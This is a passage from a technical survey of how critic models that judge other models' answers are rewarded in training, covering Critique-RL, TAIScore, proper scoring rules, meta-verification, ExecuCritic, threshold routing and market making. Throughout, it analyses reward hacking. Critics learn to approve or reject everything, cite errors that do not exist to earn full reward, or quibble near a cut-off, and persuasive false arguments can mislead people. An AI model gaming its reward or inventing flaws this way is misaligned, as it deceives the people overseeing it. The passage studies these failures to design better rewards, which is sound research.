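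Part of the explanation is probably that each reward depends only weakly on whether the verdict is correct. With the mark of the revision, objecting to a flawed answer gives 0.4 more reward on average than silence, and silence about a sound answer gives 0.2 more than objecting. With the correction reward, the difference for sound answers is only 0.04. A reward for the verdict itself would give a difference of 1 in both cases. When the differences are this small, learning to object more or less often overall is likely to be easier than learning to find arithmetic mistakes. Changing the 0.2 to another number would only move the cut-off and would not help the critic estimate $p$.

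The second reward, the change in the mark, looks like a fairer measure of the critic's contribution, but it trains the critic in the same way as the first. The two differ by $m(y)$, and the generator has already written $y$ when the critic begins. In this kind of training, each critique pushes the critic's weights towards making that critique more likely, in proportion to its reward. Averaged over the critiques $c$ that the critic might write, the push from the extra term is

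$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\, m(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x, y) \,\right] = m(y)\, \nabla \sum_c \pi(c \mid x, y) = m(y)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

where $\pi(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic writes $c$, and $\nabla$ is the change in a quantity as the weights change. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the term cancels out. In a method that compares critiques of the same answer, it disappears even sooner, like any bonus that the whole group shares. This explains why Xi and colleagues found both rewards conservative. The argument would fail if one network wrote both the first answer and the critique, because it could then increase the change by making the first answer worse.

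It also helps to explain why CTRL still taught its critic to repair more programs, even though it too rewards the critic for the revision's mark. On CodeContests, 92% of the first programs were wrong, so even a critic with no judgement would have put $p$ far above 1/3. MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, is closer to the GSM8K case, because the generator got 78% of them right at the first attempt. There, the trained critic spoiled fewer programs than the untrained one (1.4% against 3.5%), but it also repaired fewer (2.4% against 3.5%). Better verdicts could explain why it spoiled fewer, but it seems more likely that it repaired fewer because it had become more cautious.

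### Adding a reward for the verdict

The remedy that Xi and colleagues propose, and call Critique-RL, trains the critic in two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. This is an accuracy reward, and no revision takes place. In Stage II, the critic earns

$$m(y') + \beta_1 \, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2 \, \text{KL}$$

Here $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the Stage I reward, and KL is a penalty that grows as the critic drifts from the version Stage I produced. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each part. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.

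Repeating the calculation with the extra term, and leaving out the KL penalty, objecting pays when

$$p\,(a + \beta_1) > (1-p)\,(b + \beta_1)$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$, raising $\beta_1$ from 0.2 to 0.9 moves the cut-off from 0.4 to about 0.46. This is a move further towards caution, which by itself would make a conservative critic worse, so the gain has to come from better judgement. The higher $\beta_1$ raises the value of a right verdict from 0.6 to 1.3 on a flawed answer and from 0.4 to 1.1 on a sound one. Stage I has also given the critic some practice at estimating $p$, so fewer answers fall near the cut-off.

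The main results compare this critic with one trained by imitation and one trained with CTRL's reward. The figures below are for models with 7 billion parameters. MATH is a collection of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Critic | MATH: answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | GSM8K: answers correct | GSM8K: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
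| Imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the improvement was much smaller. The generator scored 63.4% alone, 65.0% with the CTRL critic and 65.7% with Critique-RL. The paper's main result is an average gain of 9.0 points over the three sets compared with using no critic. Training with CTRL's reward gave a gain of 5.1 points, so rewarding the verdict as well added about 4.

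Xi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | MATH: answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | AQuA: answers correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Both, but Stage II pays only for the revision | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
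| Both, but Stage II pays for the change in the mark | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Both, but Stage II uses the correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

By the argument above, the version that uses the change in the mark should train the critic exactly as the full method does, so its 2.8-point lower score on AQuA should be due to chance. Most of the other gaps in AQuA answer scores are no larger than that, so they can't show which part of the method helped.

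Verdict accuracy is more informative. On AQuA, it fell from 68.2% after Stage I to 61.6% when Stage II rewarded the critic only for the revision and dropped the KL penalty. Rewarding improvement can therefore make a critic worse at judging answers. The version without Stage I did fairly well on MATH, which suggests that rewarding verdicts at some point matters more than rewarding them first. When verdicts were also rewarded, the reward for improvement did little harm.

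Better verdicts don't always produce many more correct answers. Xi and colleagues also paired their critics with a stronger generator, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They tested it on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data. The Critique-RL critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the critic trained by imitation. But the generator's final accuracy was 30.4% with the Critique-RL critic and 29.8% with the imitation-trained one.

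The generator answered 21.6% of the questions correctly on its own, so a critic that passed every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time. The imitation critic was barely more accurate, yet the generator gained 8 points after reading its critiques. Much of that gain may have come from having a second attempt. An improvement reward credits the critic with progress that the generator might have made anyway.

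Xi and colleagues did examine the critiques themselves, using GPT-4o to check 600 that had led to a repair against reference solutions. GPT-4o found the critic's verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. Because the sample included only critiques that led to a repair, it can't show how often the critic objected to correct answers.

### Improvement without an answer key

Both CTRL and Critique-RL depend on knowing which revisions are correct. In a smaller experiment on news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the answer key with a reward model, a network that scores text. The critic had to predict the reward model's score for the first summary, and its average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale. Summaries revised with the trained critic scored 20.8 on the reward model's scale, against 19.9 with an untrained critic and 19.7 with no revision. The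 same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer the new summaries.

Kim and colleagues (August 2026), whose training loop was the opening example, examine tasks without an answer key in more depth. They argue that the quality of the revision is a poor measure of the critique in these tasks, because a capable generator may improve its text while ignoring the advice, and good advice can fail because the generator can't carry it out.

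They tested the second possibility on 1,000 writing tasks. They kept the generator fixed and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. A judge model rated the larger critics' feedback higher in all five comparisons, but the improvement from revision rose by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. In two of the five, the generator followed the advice less closely. When they instead kept the critique fixed and used a larger model to revise, the improvement rose by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

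One of their examples, chosen to show the pattern, is a martial-arts story in which calligraphy is supposed to shape the plot. The smaller critic suggested a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator added both. The larger critic recommended redesigning the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the ending together. The generator added a few symbols but left the rival unconnected to the climax. The judge rated the larger critic's feedback higher, 9.0 to 8.3, but scored the generator's use of it at 3.5, compared with 8.75 for its use of the smaller critic's.

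Kim and colleagues then trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing only the reward. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B acted as judge for all three. For the critique-quality reward, the judge sees the critique but no revision, and the reward is the average of six ratings for qualities such as how specific and accurate the feedback is. For the outcome-gain reward, the judge compares the two drafts without seeing the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The third reward is their own proposal, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore). This is the 1-to-10 score from the opening example, which the judge gives after reading the critique and both drafts together.

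They measured the results in two ways. First, they had the untrained generator revise its answers once with each critic's help. Second, they trained the generator on the revisions that a judge preferred and tested what it wrote without a critic. WritingBench is a collection of writing tasks scored out of 100. The last column shows the percentage of expected key points that a research report covered.

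| Critic | WritingBench gain from one revision | WritingBench after training the generator | Key points after training the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | +1.5 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| Critique-quality reward | +1.9 | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Outcome-gain reward | +2.1 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| TAIScore | +2.8 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

TAIScore beat the other two rewards on all six measures that Kim and colleagues report. Its lead is clear when the critic helps directly, and smaller once the generator has learned from the revisions. On WritingBench, the outcome-gain critic delivered 3.3 points, compared with 3.6 for TAIScore. The reported variation of about 0.1 points comes from sampling several sets of answers from one trained model, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

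The researchers tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. The generator's revisions gained 1.0 point with no critique, 1.0 with a generic request to improve clarity and relevance, 0.6 with a TAIScore critique written for a different task, and 2.8 with the critique written for its own task. About a third of the improvement would have happened without a critique, and most of the rest depended on advice about that particular text.

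Progress the generator would have made without help is less of a problem for the outcome-gain reward than Kim and colleagues suggest. They trained by comparing four critiques of the same draft, so this progress is the same on average for all four and cancels out, as $m(y)$ did. Noise remains, as does an uninformative tie whenever all four revisions beat the first draft. TAIScore has ten levels and should tie less often, which could account for part of its lead. Ties can't be the only reason the rewards differ, since the critique-quality reward has the finest scale of the three and did worst.

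The case for fitting the critic to its generator is stronger. Kim and colleagues trained TAIScore critics to help three models and used each critic to produce training data for the same 8-billion-parameter generator. The critic trained with that generator raised its WritingBench score by 3.6 points. Critics trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it by 2.8 and 2.3 points. Three alternating rounds, in which the critic was retrained as the generator changed, brought the score to 76.7 with no more training data than the single round.

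All these scores came from models, and the reward came from one judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions using the same instructions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that both judges ranked, where guessing would give 50%. Three people also compared answers to 50 writing tasks without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with TAIScore on 42 tasks and the original generator on 3. They also preferred the TAIScore generator to the one trained on gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7, and retraining in rounds to a single round by 36 to 5. They did not compare TAIScore with the outcome-gain or critique-quality reward, so the ranking of the three rewards is based only on automatic scores.

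These experiments also gave the critic no way to approve a text. Its instructions were to give feedback on the most important issues, with no mention that there might be none. The judge can give a low score to advice about a weakness that isn't real, but when it compares four critiques of an excellent draft, the highest-scoring objection is still rewarded.

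## Paying the critic for being right

An accuracy reward, like the one in Critique-RL's first stage, gives the critic 1 for each correct verdict, regardless of how the generator fares. The critic therefore gains nothing by persuading a judge to reject a sound answer, or by overpraising an answer to share in the generator's reward. It can also earn its reward by approving an answer, which Kim and colleagues' critics had no way to do. The generator's reward can still depend on the critic's verdict.

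In the example of 100 answers, 70 sound and 30 flawed, objecting to every answer earned the critic the most reward under opposed rewards with a fallible judge. Under an accuracy reward, it earns 30 out of a possible 100.

### Approving everything

A critic that approves everything earns 70 without reading any answers. If $p$ is the critic's estimate of the chance that an answer is flawed, it expects to earn more by objecting than by approving only when $p$ is above one half. Suppose the critic has learned to sort the answers into two groups of 50, one with 20 flawed answers and the other with 10. This sorting is informative, but even in the worse group the chance of a flaw is only 40%, so the critic does best by approving both groups and still earns 70.

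When most answers are wrong, the critic has the opposite incentive, to reject everything. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a generator and a critic together on maths problems and rewarded the critic for verdicts that matched the answer key. The generator got most problems wrong at first, and the critic soon called every solution incorrect. The remedy was to weight correct and incorrect answers in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that each answer of the rarer kind counted for more. On the 100 answers, this would cut the sound answers' share of the total weight from 70% to about 60%, which would weaken the incentive to approve everything but not remove it.

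Balanced training data removes any advantage from always giving the same verdict. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. A critic that always gives the same verdict is then right half the time, and guessing from how hard the problem looks does no better.

After training on a balanced mix of sound and flawed answers, a critic will make a larger share of false objections on ordinary answers, because fewer of them are flawed. Suppose it catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly faults 20% of sound ones. On a balanced set of 100 answers, 10 of its 50 objections would be false. On the original 100, of which 30 are flawed, 14 of its 38 objections would be false. The mix of answers can also distort a test of the critic. In *CLUE* (2025), GPT-4o often accepted incorrect solutions, but its accuracy looked much better on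 a stronger generator's work because fewer of those solutions were wrong.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Developers can instead ask the critic for a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true estimate earns the most on average. The Brier score is the best-known example. If the critic states a probability $q$ that the answer is flawed, its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is flawed and $q^2$ when it is sound. For a critic that can't tell the 100 answers apart, the results are:

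| Stated chance of a flaw | Penalty if flawed | Penalty if sound | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The true rate, 30%, gives the lowest penalty. This holds for any $p$, because the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The critic controls only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. The other term falls as the critic gets better at telling answers apart. Sorting the answers into groups with a 40% and a 20% chance of a flaw earned no extra reward under the accuracy reward, but here it lowers the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.20, a small improvement that training can build on.

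If one model writes both the answer and the probability, it could avoid any penalty by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong and giving it a probability of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) prevents this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. A model that honestly reports its answer's chance $s$ of being correct then earns $s - s(1-s) = s^2$ on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more.

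The training algorithm can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. The group comparison from *DeepSeekMath* divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models overconfident. They trained a toy model to predict yes-or-no outcomes for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. With the division, the model learned to predict 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without the division.

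The reason is that once most of the model's guesses lie above 50%, its rewards vary more when the outcome is "no" than when it is "yes". Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the results of gene experiments became overconfident in the same way, but its yes-or-no accuracy was almost the same with and without the division, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the division can also make a model underconfident, depending on how the rewards are spread. The toy model saw only a question's category, so it resembled a critic that can't distinguish between similar answers.

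### Scores from mathematicians

An accuracy reward is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) labels solutions by their final answers, and notes that some reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Under these labels, a critic that points out the flaw in such a solution loses its reward. Proofs are even harder to label, since many have no final answer to check.

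Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, took their ground truth from mathematicians. They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs. Experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then predicts the score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the critic's is $s'$, the reward is

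$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A separate format reward is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, and training multiplies the two.

This rule encourages an unsure critic to choose the middle score. Suppose the critic thinks a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. Predicting 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while predicting 0 or 1 earns an average of 0.5. But the critic needs a minor error to justify a score of 0.5, and it may not have found one.

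Shao and colleagues identify a more serious loophole. When a proof is flawed, the critic can earn the full reward by predicting the right score and citing errors that don't exist. For example, if a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, a critic that predicts the right score but reports a nonexistent sign error earns as much as one that points out the division.

Wang and colleagues measured a similar decline in models that choose the better of two answers. When the reward depended only on the choice, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Another model had to match human experts' reasons as well as choose correctly, and its choices earned almost the same reward during training. The rewards for correct choices therefore did not show that the first model's reasons were getting worse.

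### Checking the critic's reasons

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check of whether the errors named in a critique exist and justify its score. Experts rated critiques written by the first version of the critic, again using 0, 0.5 and 1. A critique gets 0 if all the errors it names are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they are all valid and its wording and score are right. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. They then retrained the critic with the reward

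$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows what the critic earns on a proof that the experts scored 0.5, if the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Critique | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real error, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
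| Names the real error and an invented one, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented error, predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names no error, predicts 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before meta-verification, the first three critiques would all have received a reward of 1. Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them would still have given some reward for the invented error.

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions. The meta-verifier must accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so only the score reward discourages the critic from missing a flaw. With the meta-verifier in place, a critic that suspects a minor error but can't find it earns more reward by approving the proof than by making up an error.

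On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Each critique was rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of critiques had something wrong, and an average of 0.96 means that 4% to 8% did.

However, the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and the training reward, so the average would also have risen if the critic had learned to invent errors that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. New expert ratings could have ruled this out, but the paper reports none for this comparison. Naming fewer errors could also raise the average, although a critic that stopped objecting would probably have become worse at predicting scores.

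Wang and colleagues also multiply a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, but they compare the model's reasons with ones that people wrote. Adding the reward for reasons also improved the verdicts, raising a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% with the verdict reward alone to 79.1% with both. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

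### Letting test results train the critic

For computer programs, running the tests can replace the experts. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, September 2026) trained a generator and a critic together on the same programs. Each had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a fixed, shared model. The critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The probability it puts on "pass" is its score for the program, $\hat{s}$.

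The critic learns directly from three penalties, without a reinforcement-learning reward. The main penalty, a proper scoring rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the actual test result. The second applies when a passing program doesn't score at least 0.2 higher than a failing one. The third is for misidentifying the type of failure, such as a timeout or a bad import.

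The generator writes eight programs for each problem, and the critic's scores adjust how much it learns from each one:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\, \rho\, S_i$$

Here $A_i$ is program $i$'s usual advantage, based on its test result, and $S_i$ is the critic's score for it, measured relative to the group in the same way. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for those eight programs. If the scores are uncorrelated with the results, $\rho$ is zero and the generator learns from the tests alone. If the critic ranks the programs backwards, $\rho$ is negative and reverses the effect of the critic's scores.

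Training reinforces a passing program more strongly when the critic's confidence in it was higher. But when all eight programs fail, the correlation can't be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from these groups either, so the critic seems unable to help the generator where help would matter most.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning without a critic. The system fixed 18.3% of the 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14.6% without a critic. Over three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for that gain was 1.9 to 5.5 points. Leaving the critic's scores out of the generator's update lowered the benchmark average to 45.2%, and trusting them fully every time ($\rho = 1$) lowered it to 46.0%.

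Some of the gain came from extra attempts. During testing, the system could write up to three rounds of programs, using the critic's comments when a round failed. With a single round, the average was 46.9%.

Joint training also made the critic's probabilities better calibrated. Their average gap from the actual pass rate fell from 21 percentage points for an untrained critic to 6, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.246 to 0.137. The untrained critic's penalty was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%.

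It's less clear how well the trained critic distinguishes good programs from bad ones. According to the paper, the critic scores a passing program above a failing one 72.8% of the time, and its scores have a rank correlation of 0.71 with the test results. Unless many scores are tied, a correlation that high would mean that it orders about 91% of such pairs correctly. The two figures may come from different groupings of the programs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

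Cao and He note that their method needs a working test for every training problem. They saw no sign of the generator exploiting the critic, but they didn't study what happens if the critic starts out adversarial. The check on the diagnosis also covers only which of seven types of failure the critic names. A critic can name the right type and still explain the bug wrongly, so the method narrows the loophole in DeepSeekMath-V2's original reward but doesn't close it.

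### Correct verdicts and useful advice

Accuracy rewards can require a lot of human work where no test or answer key exists. For DeepSeekMath-V2, experts had to score both proofs and critiques, although an automatic procedure replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. Wang and colleagues needed people's written reasons as well as their choices.

A critic can also give a correct verdict without helping the generator repair its answer. Tang and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate critiques that had reached the right verdict. The model's verdict accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths exam rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the generator's score after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error but then gave vague advice or restated the problem. The verdict accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because the generator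 solved only 14.4% of the problems unaided. On that mix of answers, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward improved the revisions more, raising the score to 18.5%. When Tang and colleagues trained the critic for another 300 steps, the score reached 19.6% with the accuracy reward alone and 21.2% when they also rewarded the critic for repairs that followed a correct rejection. With a stronger generator distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the extra training with both rewards raised the 2025 exam score from 55.1% to 56.3% but lowered the 2024 score from 73.5% to 72.8%. Critique-RL also trains the critic with the accuracy reward first and adds a reward for repairs later.

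## Using a threshold to decide who is paid

Accuracy rewards depend on knowing whether each answer is correct. Threshold routing needs only a judge's opinion. After reading the answer and the critique, the judge gives the answer a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a cut-off $t$, the generator earns the reward, and otherwise the critic does:

$$r_G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge t \\ 0 & \text{if } s < t \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_C = 1 - r_G$$

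The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a kind of opposed reward. Wu and colleagues split the reward the same way in RLAC, but there a validator's yes-or-no verdict on a single claim determines which model gets it.

This simplified rule is an illustration rather than a published system, and the scores in the examples are hypothetical. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar rule. It scores a model's replies to hostile prompts, then fine-tunes the model that wrote the prompts on low-scoring exchanges and the model that replied on high-scoring ones. It fine-tunes neither model on exchanges that score in between.

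### Where the critic's effort goes

Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and a sound answer would score 0.62 without a critique. If the critic makes a spurious complaint that lowers the score by 0.05, to 0.57, the whole reward moves from the generator to the critic.

The same complaint earns nothing if it lowers an answer's score from 0.70 to 0.65, because 0.65 is still above the cut-off. A serious and correct criticism that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.65 also earns nothing. If an answer would score 0.30 anyway, the critic earns the full reward whatever it writes, so the reward does not encourage it to work out what is wrong.

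In practice a judge's scores vary from one reading to the next, which makes the edge less sharp. If this variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a complaint that costs $d$ against an answer that would otherwise average $s_0$ earns the reward with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t - s_0 + d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and the same complaint, the critic's chances are:

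| Average score without the complaint | Chance of reward if silent | Chance of reward with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.62 | 34% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

When a critic is trained by group comparison, all its critiques of a hopeless answer earn the same reward, so it learns neither bad habits nor how to describe the answer's flaws. It learns mostly from answers near the cut-off, where a quibble can earn as much as a real criticism.

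The generator also has little incentive to improve answers far from the cut-off. Raising an answer's score from 0.20 to 0.50 earns no reward. Neither does raising it from 0.70 to 0.95, unless critics can lower the score by more than 0.10. If they can usually lower it by 0.05, the generator needs to reach 0.65 and has no incentive to score higher.

### Moving the cut-off

The earlier example of 100 answers, 70 sound and 30 flawed, can show what happens when developers raise or lower $t$. Suppose that without a critique, the flawed answers' scores would be spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.90, with some scoring high because they are persuasive. Of the sound answers, 10 would score in the 0.50s, 14 in the 0.60s, 20 in the 0.70s, 18 in the 0.80s and 8 in the 0.90s, evenly spread within each range. A false objection lowers a sound answer's score by 0.05, and naming a real flaw lowers a flawed answer's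 score by 0.20. The judge's scores have no random variation, and the critic objects whenever doing so would earn it the reward.

| Cut-off | Sound answers rejected | Of these, rejected because of a false objection | Flawed answers accepted | Flawed answers rejected even without a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 34 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

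Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 halves the number of flawed answers accepted but more than triples the number of sound answers rejected. False objections change the outcome more often as the cut-off rises towards the scores where most sound answers lie, and would do so less often above those scores. A higher cut-off also lets the critic earn more rewards without naming a flaw. At 0.60, it does this for half of the flawed answers.

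The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains a verifier with a penalty of 0.8 for accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) and 0.3 for rejecting a right one. With these penalties, the total for the table is 9.5 at a cut-off of 0.50, 9.1 at 0.60 and 10.2 at 0.70, so 0.60 is the best of the four cut-offs. If the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, 0.40 and 0.50 would tie for best.

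Models that judge proofs differ in strictness even without a set cut-off. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level mathematics and had experts mark the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs and wrongly accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, wrongly rejected only 17 but wrongly accepted 251.

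In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a real error. A critic rewarded by such a judge could do well by complaining about notation. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. The critic earns the same reward for a score below the cut-off whether or not the judge's reasons are right.

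### Paying by degrees

One way to remove the sudden jump in reward at the cut-off is to give the generator $s$ and the critic $1 - s$. The false complaint about the answer at 0.62 then shifts only 0.05 of the reward to the critic. A valid criticism that lowers an answer's score by 0.30 shifts six times as much, even if the answer started at 0.95. But the critic now gains a little from false complaints about any answer, not just those near the cut-off.

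The usual training algorithm can make that small reward count as much as a large one. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the answer that scored 0.62. Three leave the score unchanged and one makes the false complaint. Graded rewards for the four would be 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.43, and threshold rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1. The false complaint's advantage is +1.73 in both cases, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Kim and colleagues normalised all three of their critic rewards this way.

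Grading does help when the critic also finds a real flaw. Suppose the answer at 0.62 is flawed, and one of the other critiques lowers the score to 0.32 by naming the flaw. The four rewards are then 0.38, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.68. The real criticism has an advantage of +1.71 and the false complaint −0.30, so training encourages the first and discourages the second. With the threshold, both would have earned 1, and training would have encouraged them equally.

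A sound answer has no real flaw for the critic to report instead of the false complaint. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as Bereket and Leskovec did in part of their experiment, would keep the training update proportional to the reward. The false complaint's advantage would be about 0.04 under graded rewards and 0.75 under the threshold. Training would still favour false complaints, but much more slowly.

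The grades don't have to be evenly spaced. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) rewards a critic for the improvement after revision, and argues that raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 is harder than raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. It therefore weights each small gain by

$$\omega(s) = \frac{1}{1 - s + \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. Adding up these weighted gains from the first score $s_o$ to the revised score $s_r$ gives

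$$g = \int_{s_o}^{s_r} \omega(s)\, ds = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}\right)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.05, raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.41. This encourages critics to look for subtle flaws in good drafts, which a threshold gives them no reason to do. The same curve would be risky in a scheme that rewards the critic for lowering a score, because the critic would earn the most by quibbling about nearly perfect answers.

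### Paying for the change in score

Another fix is to have the judge score the answer before reading the critique ($s_0$) and again after ($s$), and give the critic the difference, $s_0 - s$. If an answer scores 0.30 both times, the critic gets nothing, so it is no longer rewarded just because the answer was already bad.

However, for a critic trained by group comparison, this has the same effect as graded rewards, because the first score cancels out, as the first answer's mark did for Xi and colleagues. The difference matters if the critic can choose which answers to examine, because it would no longer gain by choosing the worst. The critic still receives a reward of 0.05 for a false complaint.

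Developers could ignore small changes in score. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026) does this to track a model's progress on physics problems, not to set rewards. The judge records progress only if the score has moved by more than a set amount, typically 5 points. If developers used this rule to reward critics, the smallest complaints would earn nothing, but a false complaint that did just enough damage to pass the threshold would earn the reward. The rule also ignores direction, so a critique that made the solution much worse would count as progress.

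*AI safety via market making* proposes a more elaborate version, in which the critic's reward depends on how far it moves a person's opinion from what another model predicted. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. A predictor estimates the probability that the person will answer yes at the end of the exchange.
2. An adversary, which plays the part of the critic, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that estimate.
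3. The predictor sees the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The two repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing. Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

In this scheme, the adversary earns nothing for a complaint the predictor expects. If the predictor knows that a complaint will lower the person's probability from 0.62 to 0.57, it estimates 0.57. The adversary could do better by explaining why the complaint is wrong. But the predictor learns what people will believe after hearing the arguments, and the proposal acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and argues that it rewards truthful contributions. That argument depends on people not being misled by false arguments.

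A reply to the proposal argues that market making also demands more of the judge than debate does. In debate, the judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, but in market making the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. The reply gives the example of adding up $N$ numbers when each argument can combine only two. The number of steps needed to settle the total is proportional to $\log N$ in debate and to $N$ in market making.

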